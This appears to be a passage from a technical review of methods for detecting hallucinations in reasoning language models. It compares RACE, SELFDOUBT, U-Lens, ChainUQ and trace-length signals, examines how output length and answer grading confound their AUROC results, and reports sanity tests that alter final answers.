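The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and discarded main outputs that had not finished their reasoning by then, which probably excluded many of the harder questions. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) measured traces from two models with 8 billion parameters and found that the average length exceeded 2,048 tokens on every task, ranging from 2,090 on factual questions to 7,808 on programming problems. On questions that combine several facts, including questions from HotpotQA, the averages were 2,210 and 2,969 tokens. The RACE results therefore apply mainly to questions that a model can answer after fairly brief reasoning. The stated filter covers only main outputs, so some samples may have been cut off before giving an answer.

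For each pair of model and dataset, the table shows RACE's AUROC, multiplied by 100, followed by that of the best existing method. Choosing the best method separately for each pair makes this a demanding comparison.

| Reasoning model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 77.62 / 74.66 | 80.60 / 77.22 | 78.61 / 75.91 | 78.27 / 72.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 78.56 / 75.37 | 81.81 / 77.55 | 72.14 / 67.95 | 74.43 / 69.74 |
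| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 79.73 / 76.26 | 87.03 / 84.83 | 75.80 / 71.26 | 79.03 / 73.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.41 / 75.80 | 89.67 / 87.11 | 75.83 / 72.57 | 79.87 / 78.74 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 77.93 / 74.18 | 85.54 / 83.44 | 77.81 / 73.19 | 79.37 / 77.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.01 / 78.19 | 90.96 / 88.75 | 76.30 / 72.45 | 77.40 / 80.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 76.71 / 75.43 | 83.14 / 81.56 | 73.04 / 66.72 | 88.95 / 88.30 |

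RACE comes first in 27 of the 28 comparisons, with an average lead of about 3 points. In most of them, the strongest existing method is SINdex or Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, both of which compare only the text of the answers. SINdex is also one of RACE's four scores, so RACE's lead over it measures what the other three add.

The exception is QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 80.33 and RACE 77.40. SINdex (79.16) and length-normalized predictive entropy (78.34) also beat RACE, so adding the other three scores to SINdex made the result worse. The NLI classifier is one possible cause, since SelfCheckGPT uses the same one and scored only 57.01 on those outputs. But SelfCheckGPT scored almost as low with GLM-Z1-9B on SQuAD (57.58), where RACE beat every other method.

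The results for Qwen2.5-14B help show where the gain comes from. When the researchers asked the model to think step by step, RACE beat the best existing method by 1.6 to 2.7 points. When the model answered directly, RACE used the whole output as both reasoning and answer. In that setting, RACE led by about a point on three datasets and lost to semantic entropy on SQuAD, 85.02 to 85.71. So perhaps a third of RACE's usual 3-point lead comes from combining several scores, and the rest from access to the reasoning.

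RACE's advantage also depends on extraction. Wang and colleagues tested a version that compares raw traces, and it trailed RACE by 1.1 to 7.8 points in all 28 comparisons. On SQuAD, it did worse than SINdex alone for every reasoning model. (The formula for this version still includes entity omission, which requires an extracted chain, so it is unclear exactly how they computed it.)

### The failure of probability-based scores

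Scores based on answer-token probabilities do badly on the reasoning models. On the three datasets without passages, length-normalized predictive entropy has an average AUROC of 54.7 across the six models with accessible probabilities, and semantic entropy averages 55.9. SINdex averages 76.3 on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-14B answering directly, the averages are much closer, at 73.1 for predictive entropy, 70.9 for semantic entropy and 74.8 for SINdex. P(true) varies widely between models. On TriviaQA, its AUROC is 83.44 for GLM-Z1-9B but 41.04 for the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, which means that for the latter it tends to rate correct answers as riskier than incorrect ones.

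A likely cause is that these probabilities are conditional on the trace, which often determines the answer. But that may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-14B's answer also follows its own reasoning when it reasons step by step. Predictive entropy's score does fall, to 66.5, but semantic entropy's score rises to 76.1. An ordinary model's reasoning may determine its answer less fully. Alternatively, reasoning models may write longer answers, which leads semantic entropy's strict entailment test to put answers that agree into separate clusters.

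Probability-based scores work better on SQuAD. Semantic entropy scores from 64.24 to 80.33 across the same six models and beats RACE for QwQ-32B. This may be because the passage provided with each question leaves less to recall or infer during reasoning.

### Which scores matter

Wang and colleagues removed each score in turn, and also tried each one alone, for five reasoning models on HotpotQA:

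| Score | AUROC lost by removing it | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chain consistency | 2.04 to 3.33 | 74.98 to 79.81 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.23 to 2.19 | 74.18 to 78.19 |
| Alignment | 0.23 to 0.74 | 67.33 to 69.43 |
| Entity omission | 0.14 to 0.42 | 51.07 to 57.39 |

Removing chain consistency lowers performance the most for every model. For the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, chain consistency alone reaches 79.81, slightly above the 79.73 for all four scores combined, so the other three scores add nothing. They add between 1.2 and 3.1 points for the other four models. The attention weights hardly matter, since giving every step the same weight lowers performance by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

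Chain consistency may work partly because the chains restate their answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that RACE can lose much of its accuracy when researchers remove the stated answer.

Alignment carries some information, with an AUROC near 68 when used alone, yet removing it makes little difference. One reason could be overlap with the other scores. Another could be scale, since average token entropies are often small and so have little effect on an unweighted sum. To see whether better weights would help, Wang and colleagues fitted them to the first 20% of a dataset, using the correct labels, and tested them on the rest:

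| Model and dataset | AUROC, equal weights | AUROC, fitted weights | Chain consistency | Answer uncertainty | Alignment | Entity omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-Open | 76.55 | 79.71 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 78.33 | 78.76 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, NQ-Open | 72.30 | 76.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, HotpotQA | 78.46 | 79.73 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

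Fitting the weights adds 3 to 5 points on NQ-Open and about 1 point or less on HotpotQA. Alignment gets the largest weight, or ties for it, in all four cases, while answer uncertainty never gets more than 0.13. Those small weights are consistent with the entropy formula, because the total counts answer uncertainty one time too many. But they could equally be correcting for scale, since a score with a wide range needs less weight to have the same effect. Rescaling all four scores to the same spread before fitting would help separate the two explanations. Fitting also requires several hundred labeled answers, which the original version doesn't need.

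### Adding the reasoning scores to other methods

The researchers also replaced SINdex with other answer-level methods and kept the remaining three scores. In this table for HotpotQA, the number in parentheses is the AUROC of the answer-level method alone:

| Reasoning model | Three scores only | With SINdex (RACE) | With Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | With SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 75.43 | 77.62 (74.50) | 78.08 (74.66) | 76.10 (69.17) |
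| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 77.79 | 78.56 (74.98) | 79.60 (75.37) | 77.89 (70.30) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 79.50 | 79.73 (76.17) | 80.70 (76.26) | 80.46 (74.83) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 77.45 | 77.93 (74.18) | 79.15 (73.28) | 77.67 (68.53) |
| QwQ-32B | 80.02 | 81.01 (78.19) | 81.03 (76.25) | 79.51 (69.96) |

The three scores improve every method for every model. SelfCheckGPT gains the most, 6 to 10 points, mainly because it starts lowest. The three scores do almost as well without SelfCheckGPT, and slightly better for QwQ-32B.

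Replacing SINdex with Semantic Embedding Uncertainty improves RACE for all five models, although the difference is negligible for QwQ-32B. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty does not need clusters and, like chain consistency, usually lies between 0 and 1. Either property could explain the improvement. SINdex therefore seems replaceable and is probably not the best choice for RACE.

### Tests by other researchers

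Two later papers, which share an author, use RACE as a baseline for their own detectors. Zhang and colleagues ran the official code with six sampled traces per question, and Fang and colleagues followed the original implementation. Both used Qwen3-8B and the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and both included kinds of questions that the original tests did not, such as TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

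| Questions | Tested by | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1, 8B version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Zhang and colleagues | 86.57 | 49.94 |
| TruthfulQA | Zhang and colleagues | 67.57 | 62.44 |
| TruthfulQA | Fang and colleagues | 80.82 | 61.23 |
| Several-fact questions | Fang and colleagues | 74.58 | 64.62 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Zhang and colleagues | 72.55 | 68.59 |
| Competition mathematics | Zhang and colleagues | 63.02 | 53.55 |
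| Competition mathematics, harder mix | Fang and colleagues | 70.55 | 62.62 |
| Programming | Fang and colleagues | 77.14 | 59.02 |

RACE scored only 49.94 on TriviaQA, where Wang and colleagues reported 81.81 for the same model. Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a measure of word overlap all scored between 49.9 and 50.4 in the same test. Because all four methods failed in the same way, there was probably a problem with the sampled outputs or the setup, and the result is weak evidence about RACE itself.

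The other results are harder to dismiss. For the DeepSeek model, RACE scores below 70 on every task, while Wang and colleagues reported 72 to 82. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the two papers differ by 13 points. Each used only about 200 test questions, so an error of 3 or 4 points would be normal, but a 13-point gap is too large to be due to chance alone. The papers used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers also have little incentive to optimize a baseline that competes with their own method.

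RACE's advantage over other sampling methods is better supported than its absolute scores. Fang and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, word overlap and EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary between samples. RACE came first in six of eight tests. With the DeepSeek model, word overlap beat it on mathematics, and semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT beat it on programming. RACE's components are poorly suited to these tasks. The extractor was trained on factual questions, entity omission depends on names, and Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that SINdex may not work for mathematical expressions or code.

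## What can be learned from a single reasoning trace?

RACE needs several sampled outputs for every answer it evaluates, each with a full reasoning trace. Scoring only the main output avoids generating these extra samples. CoT-UQ and UQAC do this with a few selected tokens, while other methods use the whole trace. These other methods use its token probabilities, its wording, the model's internal states, or a second model's assessment of each step. A single trace can't show whether the model would reach a different answer on another attempt, so all of these methods have to rely on signs of error within one attempt.

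### Token entropy in the trace and in the answer

The simplest of these scores is mean token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty about the next token, $H_t$, over the $T$ tokens of the trace:

$$\bar{H}(r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Averaging token-level uncertainty over the trace requires token probabilities but no labels. The same average over the answer's tokens is less useful, because the trace has often determined the answer before the model writes it.

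*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) compared entropy averaged over the whole output with entropy averaged over the answer alone. It tested three reasoning models that answer questions about images, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Whole-output entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Answer-only entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in only one combination, and in most of the others the difference was weak or reversed. Answer-token entropy is also erratic in text-only models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that its AUROC could range from 0.389 to 0.803 for a single model, depending on the benchmark.

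Averaging over the whole output doesn't always work either. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.383 and 0.513 for mean token entropy on four question-answering datasets, which is chance or worse. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step. Braun and colleagues got an average of 0.673 with three recent reasoning models, but they also used different questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reasoning training.

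### Uncertainty over time

An average over the whole trace does not show when the uncertainty arose. Wei and colleagues found that entropy tended to fall faster and end lower in correct traces. Incorrect traces varied more. Entropy also fell in these traces for three of the five models, but for two Qwen3 models it stayed flat or rose slightly on the harder problems. All five models were run on the same existing traces, so the measured entropies may be higher or lower than those of the model that wrote the text.

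Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use the shape of the curve as a detector in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. At every position they compute three quantities: the entropy; $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model wrote; and an estimate of how much $p$ would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. They use the third to look for gaps in what the model has learned.

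Entropy and $p(1-p)$ can rank the uncertainty of two predictions differently. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over 49,999 others. The entropy is 1.07 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit for an even choice between two tokens, even though the top token is far more probable than in the even choice. In contrast, $p(1-p)$ is much lower for the first prediction (0.05) than for the even choice (0.25).

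The method calculates each quantity for the next token and again for the model's eventual answer, given the trace so far, which produces six curves. It summarizes each curve by its mean over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a fitted line, and how closely the curve follows that line. A classifier trained on outputs labeled correct or incorrect then combines the resulting 30 numbers. The method therefore needs correctness labels, and it needs white-box access because the parameter estimate uses gradients.

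They trained a separate classifier for each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. With logistic regression, AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 on grade-school word problems (GSM8K). On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, and the classifiers for two models were close to chance. Most of the information came from the next-token curves, which alone scored 0.722 to 0.787 on GSM8K, compared with 0.642 to 0.755 for the answer curves.

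The extra features did not always help. For the Qwen3 model on GSM8K, next-token entropy alone scored 0.723 and all 30 features together scored 0.727. Self-Certainty, a label-free measure of how far each token's distribution is from uniform, scored 0.728. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, all 30 features together were clearly better, scoring 0.786 compared with 0.703 for both next-token entropy and Self-Certainty.

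The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens of each trace was 0.801, which suggests that one could abandon a failing attempt early. However, ordinary models often solve grade-school problems in a few hundred tokens, so 300 tokens may be most of the trace for some of the five models.

No single shape of the uncertainty curve indicates an error. Uncertainty usually fell less in incorrect traces than in correct ones. In Llama 3.1, correct traces followed a straight line more closely, while in the reasoning models, incorrect traces did. A classifier trained on one model may therefore not work on another. The paper's abstract and discussion also contradict each other about whether a steep decline indicates a correct or an incorrect trace.

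Individual uncertainty peaks are also hard to interpret. In one example, Qwen3 misread a question about rolling a die and answered 200% instead of 25%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the local average where the model committed to the misreading. But the highest peaks were at the start of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, where no error had occurred.

### Counting doubts and checks

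Reasoning traces often contain hedges, such as "maybe", and statements that the model will check something. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses the ratio of hedges to checks as a risk signal. In its simplest form, a trace with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it contains three checks and 0.5 if it contains twelve. The assumption is that doubt is less worrying if the model follows it up with a check. The method needs only the text of one trace and no correctness labels.

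Expressions of doubt vary between reasoning models, so the researchers build a separate dictionary for each one. They first prompt several language models, five times each, for single words that express doubt or checking. They keep the words that appear in most runs for most models. They then expand this shared list for each reasoning model, using unlabeled traces from that model.

Across seven models and three benchmarks, traces with no hedging were correct 96% of the time, so *SELFDOUBT* accepts them immediately. On the remaining traces, its full score did significantly better than semantic entropy with a tenth of the inference compute. With both stages, the method accepted 71% of outputs, and 90% of those were correct. The improvement depends on how often the models were right to begin with. Accepting only traces without hedges would cut the error rate from 10% to 4% if the models were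 right 90% of the time, and from 40% to 4% if they were right 60% of the time.

Counting words does not distinguish a check that could expose a mistake from one that repeats it. The method also requires the raw trace. It is meant for commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities, but the largest providers also withhold the trace, and a summary may leave out the hedges.

### A doubt signal inside the model

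A trace can lack words of doubt even when the model's internal state contains evidence of it. When Braun and colleagues searched for a published list of words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtful", they found none in 77% of Gemma 4's traces. Their method, U-Lens, looks for the same concepts in the internal state:

1. **Choose words.** Take published lists of doubt and certainty words, and sort them into four types of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt.
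2. **Find directions.** For each word, find the direction in which the internal state would have to move to make the model more likely to write it. This uses gradients averaged over generic text.
3. **Build axes.** For each type, subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction, then adjust the four results so that they are perpendicular.
4. **Read the state.** At the marker that ends the thinking, measure how far the internal state points along each axis.
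5. **Multiply.** Combine the four readings into one doubt signal, $A(r)$, and multiply it by the mean token entropy of the trace.

The readings $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ are rescaled so that their squares sum to one. The score is then

$$S(r) = A(r)\,\bar{H}(r), \qquad A(r) = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \log^2\!\left(1 + e^{2\alpha_c}\right)}$$

$A$ is 2.63 if the state points equally towards all four types of doubt (every reading is 0.5) and 0.63 if it points equally away from them (every reading is −0.5). Two traces with the same entropy can therefore differ in score by a factor of about four. But the rescaling discards the overall strength of the signal, so faint and strong doubt get the same $A$ if they contain the four types in the same proportions.

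The researchers tested three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. U-Lens had an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.696 for the best of twelve other scores. The doubt signal alone averaged 0.710, so multiplying it by entropy made almost no difference overall. For one model, Magistral, the multiplication lowered AUROC from 0.685 to 0.657.

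U-Lens needs white-box access, but no labels, extra samples or training. Some causal evidence also suggests that it measures something real. When the researchers added one of the doubt directions to a model's internal state, the model began to hesitate, even on simple questions.

### Claims, labels and an outside judge

ChainUQ uses much more outside information. It splits an output into reasoning claims and a conclusion, then estimates confidence in two stages. In the first stage, a small network takes the model's internal states as input, with the conclusion's tokens marked, and estimates the probability that the conclusion is correct. Yu and colleagues trained this network on labeled outputs from HotpotQA.

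In the second stage, a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, judges whether each reasoning claim is supported by the context, follows from earlier steps, and helps to establish the conclusion. A calibrator uses these judgements, along with token probabilities and other features, to make a second confidence estimate. The final confidence is mainly a weighted average of this estimate and the original, which doesn't use the judgements. If the original estimate is 0.8 and the new one is 0.3 with a weight of 0.6, the average is 0.5. The weights come from additional labeled outputs, and the larger model has to judge the claims in every new output.

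The first stage ranks outputs only slightly better than other trained detectors. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.759, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative, and its lead on three other datasets was between 0.001 and 0.025. The second stage appears to help much more. The table compares its Brier score with that of isotonic regression, a standard calibration method, applied to the first-stage confidence alone. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better.

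| Dataset | How answers were graded | First-stage confidence only | With reasoning evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Judge model | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | Judge model | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | Judge model | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | Exact match | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The gain almost disappears on StrategyQA, the only one of the four datasets where the model that judged the steps did not also grade the answers. On the other three, if the judge wrongly rejects a conclusion, it may also reject the steps behind it, and the calibrator then gets credit for predicting the judge's mistake. This probably explains only part of the gain, because two larger models agreed with the judge on about 96% of HotpotQA answers. StrategyQA also had a higher share of correct answers, which left less room for improvement.

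### Whose uncertainty is it?

These methods differ in how much they add to the model's own uncertainty:

| Score | What it needs from the model | Correctness labels? | Outside judge when scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trace entropy | Token probabilities | No | No |
| Uncertainty profile | Gradients | Yes | No |
| *SELFDOUBT* | Text of the trace | No | No |
| U-Lens | Internal states and token probabilities | No | No |
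| ChainUQ | Internal states and token probabilities | Yes | Yes |

Labels let a detector learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, even when the model shows no sign of uncertainty, but what it learns may not apply to other benchmarks. Braun and colleagues trained several simple classifiers on internal states, using 256 labeled responses from one benchmark and another 256 to choose the settings. Across three models, the average AUROC was between 0.754 and 0.818 on the benchmark that supplied the labels, but between 0.597 and 0.691 on the others. U-Lens, which uses no labels, scored between 0.657 and 0.743 for the same models.

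An outside judge adds knowledge that the model may lack, so it can catch a false claim that the model makes with complete confidence. No measure of the model's own uncertainty can do this. But using a judge makes ChainUQ's calibration results depend on Mistral's ability to check reasoning as well as on Llama's uncertainty.

### Trace length as a signal

An even simpler score is the number of tokens in the trace. According to Althoubi, Devic and colleagues found that it had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that reasoning training makes length informative (*Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

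Althoubi's own results on open-ended mathematics do not fit that explanation. The study covers eight model configurations: two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, two Olmo reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models. On MATH-500, output length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the four configurations with reasoning and 0.878 for the four without. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training at all. (Qwen3 with reasoning switched off is a weaker test, because its weights have still been through that training.)

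Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems but only 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice sets. Response length varies widely in competition mathematics and increases with difficulty, but it varies less on the knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks that Devic and colleagues used.

However, the tests don't isolate the effect of format. All three open-ended sets are mathematics, while the multiple-choice sets cover science and other subjects, so the subject could explain the difference. Giving the same mathematics problems with and without answer options would separate the effects of format and subject. If Althoubi's description is right, the Gemma result does show that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training.

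Length was also useful across the mixed benchmarks Braun and colleagues used, with an average AUROC of 0.686. The median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Length may be available even when nothing else is, because providers that hide the trace still charge for its tokens. A customer who receives a token count can use it as a score.

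Trace length probably predicts errors because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. Length is therefore useful for deciding which outputs to check, but it also makes other scores harder to interpret. Any score that rises with length will detect some errors, even if it measures nothing else about uncertainty.

### Removing the effect of length

One remedy is to compare only outputs of similar length. Suppose there are four short outputs, one of them wrong, and four long outputs, three of them wrong. A score that assigns one high risk value to all the long outputs and one low value to all the short ones has an overall AUROC of 0.75. Within each length group, the scores are all tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

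Braun and colleagues apply this idea with ten groups. For each model and dataset, they sort outputs by token count, divide them into ten groups of roughly equal size, calculate AUROC within each group, and average the results. These are the averages over their three models:

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
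| Self-Certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens doubt signal alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR, which measures how adding noise to the model's parameters changes the token probabilities, falls from second place among complete methods to well below mean token entropy. It sums over tokens, so its original advantage probably came largely from length. Semantic entropy is barely better than mean token entropy after matching, although it uses ten sampled outputs. The two parts of U-Lens also look more complementary here, since the full score beats the doubt signal alone by 0.023.

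Length itself stays slightly above 0.5 because outputs within a group still differ a little in length. Matching also makes the estimates less precise, because each group contains few wrong answers. With 1,000 outputs and an error rate of 20%, a group contains about 20 wrong answers on average, and groups of short outputs will usually contain fewer.

Another remedy is residualising, which means predicting the score from length and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values:

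$$s' = s - (a + bL)$$

Here $L$ is the output's length, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to many outputs. Suppose the line predicts two hedges plus one for every 500 tokens. A 4,000-token trace with 13 hedges has a residual of three, because the line predicts ten. A 1,000-token trace with six hedges has a residual of two, because the line predicts four. The traces differ by seven hedges, but by only one after adjusting for length.

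Althoubi applied this correction to a count of hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's outputs on MATH-500. The AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly below chance. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts work because they are a proxy for length, and recommends reporting length alone as a baseline for any new score.

The drop to 0.474 is strong evidence that the raw count adds little to length for this model and dataset. But hedging may still be related to doubt. Doubt can make a trace longer, since a model that writes "wait" often goes on to try another approach. Correcting for length then also removes some of the signal of doubt. A straight line may also fit poorly. Vashurin and colleagues, who proposed a similar correction in 2025, warned that it might be insufficient for multi-step reasoning.

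In *SELFDOUBT*, traces with no hedges are probably shorter than average, so their 96% accuracy could partly reflect easy questions. Comparing them with equally short traces that contain hedges would test this. The ratio of hedges to checks should be less sensitive to length than a raw count of hedges, since both hedges and checks accumulate as a trace grows.

### When the grading depends on length too

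Length can also distort the labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) examines this problem. As Althoubi explains the result, if both the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness depend on length, the score gets credit for detecting the grader's mistakes, which distorts the AUROC ranking of methods.

Suppose a model gives eight correct answers, four short and four long. The grader compares each answer's words with a short reference answer and marks the four long ones wrong because of their extra words. Length now predicts the grader's labels with an AUROC of 1, although the model has made no errors. Length matching would not correct the labels, and it could make a useful score look uninformative if that score correlated with length.

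Althoubi reduces this risk by putting answers into a standard form and then requiring an exact match, so the wording around the answer makes no difference. One source of bias remains in the multiple-choice tests, where a response counts as wrong if the grader cannot match it to an option. Such responses tend to be longer, which would inflate the AUROC of length on those tests, particularly for the Gemma models. The true gap between multiple-choice and open-ended questions may therefore be larger than reported.

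For reasoning models, token limits can create the same problem. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is long by definition, so marking it wrong makes length look more predictive. Braun and colleagues avoid this by excluding truncated outputs.

### Lengthening a trace without adding information

Matching and residualising use traces as the model wrote them, so they can't isolate the effect of extra tokens. Braun and colleagues tested this effect directly in Gemma 4, using 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is. They first obtained an answer with an empty reasoning trace. Then they inserted a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, ...") before the same answer, at 100 lengths of up to 20,000 tokens. At every length, they confirmed that the answer was still the model's most probable continuation. The question, the answer and its correctness therefore stayed the same while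 the trace grew.

Scores summed over tokens, such as total surprise and TokUR, rose as the trace grew. Scores averaged over tokens, including mean token entropy and Self-Certainty, shifted toward greater confidence because counting is highly predictable. High-confidence filler dilutes length-normalized answer scores in the same way.

The U-Lens doubt signal changed modestly at first and then leveled off, since it comes from one position at the end of the trace. The experiment did not include the full U-Lens score. That score multiplies the doubt signal by mean token entropy, so predictable filler would lower it too. Counting is an extreme case of such filler, but repeatedly restating the question or copying out earlier results could have a similar effect.

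Length matching lowers the AUROC of the doubt signal from 0.710 to 0.669, but that of mean token entropy only from 0.673 to 0.659. This differs from the filler result but is compatible with it, because a score can be unaffected by filler and still correlate with length in natural traces, where a hard question may produce both more doubt and more reasoning.

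## Do these detectors respond to the reasoning or to the answer?

Most experiments on RACE and the single-trace methods label an output only by its final answer, so a high AUROC can't show that a detector finds false steps behind right answers. Flagging such outputs lowers a detector's AUROC, because they are labeled correct.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 50 right and 50 wrong. Every wrong output contains a false step, and so do 15 of the right ones. A detector that identifies false steps perfectly gives the same high score to 65 outputs and the same low score to the other 35. Each wrong output then outranks 35 of the 50 right ones and ties with 15, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that ignored the reasoning and flagged all the wrong answers and no others would have an AUROC of 1.

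### Aims and labels

Wang and colleagues write that RACE allows detection "even when the final answer appears correct", and Pesaranghader and Li describe it as penalizing right answers reached for the wrong reasons. Their example is a model that correctly rejects a loan application but cites the wrong regulatory clause. However, Wang and colleagues formally define the task as deciding whether the main answer contains a factual hallucination, so their labels would count flagging the loan decision as a false alarm. (An answer that "appears correct" could also be a wrong one that most samples agree on. The labels do cover that case.)

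Labels based on the final answer can misrepresent the reasoning. In *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check traces from the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on simple word problems. Some traces with false reasoning ended in right answers, and some with sound reasoning ended in wrong ones.

The labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect can also be wrong. Many researchers grade answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to regrade answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, the AUROC of perplexity, which reflects average token surprise, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper's headline drop of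 45.9% divides the fall in perplexity's AUROC by the lower figure; relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. For Llama, the average AUROC of both scores rose slightly, so grading with ROUGE does not always inflate a detector's AUROC.

Three annotators who checked 200 of Mistral's answers agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers that the two graders labeled differently, so both graders are probably more accurate in ordinary use. RACE's original tests avoided the problems with ROUGE by using a judge model, but grading answers more accurately still leaves the reasoning steps unlabeled.

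### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

Editing the outputs gives a more direct test. If a detector evaluates the reasoning, it should still be able to separate good traces from bad ones when only the answer changes. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues built two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. FORCE replaces the final answer in every output with the true answer, stated in a standard form. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Each output keeps its original label, so a trace with the error 17 × 6 = 112 still counts as wrong under FORCE, even though it now ends in 102.

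They tested eight detectors on five models, prompting each model to reason step by step. The four benchmarks were puzzles about people swapping objects, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and causal reasoning (CausalT5K). Every detector received the same ten outputs per question. The table shows RACE's AUROC, multiplied by 100, under FORCE and then under REMOVE:

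| Model | Object tracking | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.17 / 54.67 | 24.28 / 59.01 | 36.88 / 70.02 | 60.60 / 64.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.20 / 60.42 | 33.58 / 48.74 | 56.87 / 63.81 | 60.00 / 55.72 |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.30 / 52.48 | 48.38 / 45.85 | 63.98 / 75.94 | 56.44 / 52.90 |
| Nemotron-30B | 27.56 / 76.16 | 60.92 / 50.68 | 59.21 / 68.94 | 67.40 / 66.90 |
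| Nova Pro | 40.91 / 46.64 | 48.00 / 56.30 | 73.42 / 72.19 | 50.58 / 53.22 |

RACE's scores under FORCE and REMOVE differ by more than 10 points in seven of the 20 combinations. With Gemma-3-27B, RACE scores higher under FORCE than under REMOVE on object tracking, but far lower on GPQA Diamond. Across all 20 combinations, it averages 53.1 under FORCE, barely above chance, and 59.7 under REMOVE.

The score of 24.28 is strange because a detector that had lost its signal would score about 50. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a score this far from 50 unless very few answers were right or very few were wrong. RACE must still have been responding to something related to correctness, but in the wrong direction.

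Zollicoffer and colleagues also gave the detectors the GPQA Diamond traces one step at a time and measured how much each new step changed a detector's score. RACE's score changed little during the reasoning and most when the final answer appeared. The scores of methods that compare whole outputs by embeddings or contradictions changed during the early steps and then leveled off. The researchers rescaled the scores separately for each method, so the results show when each method's score changes but not by how much.

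### How much do the tests prove?

Some of the failures follow from the design. Under FORCE, all ten outputs for a question have the same answer, so any measure that only compares answers has the same value for every question. The exact-match rate and a version of semantic entropy therefore score exactly 50 in all 20 combinations. This confirms the undisputed point that both measures depend on the answer.

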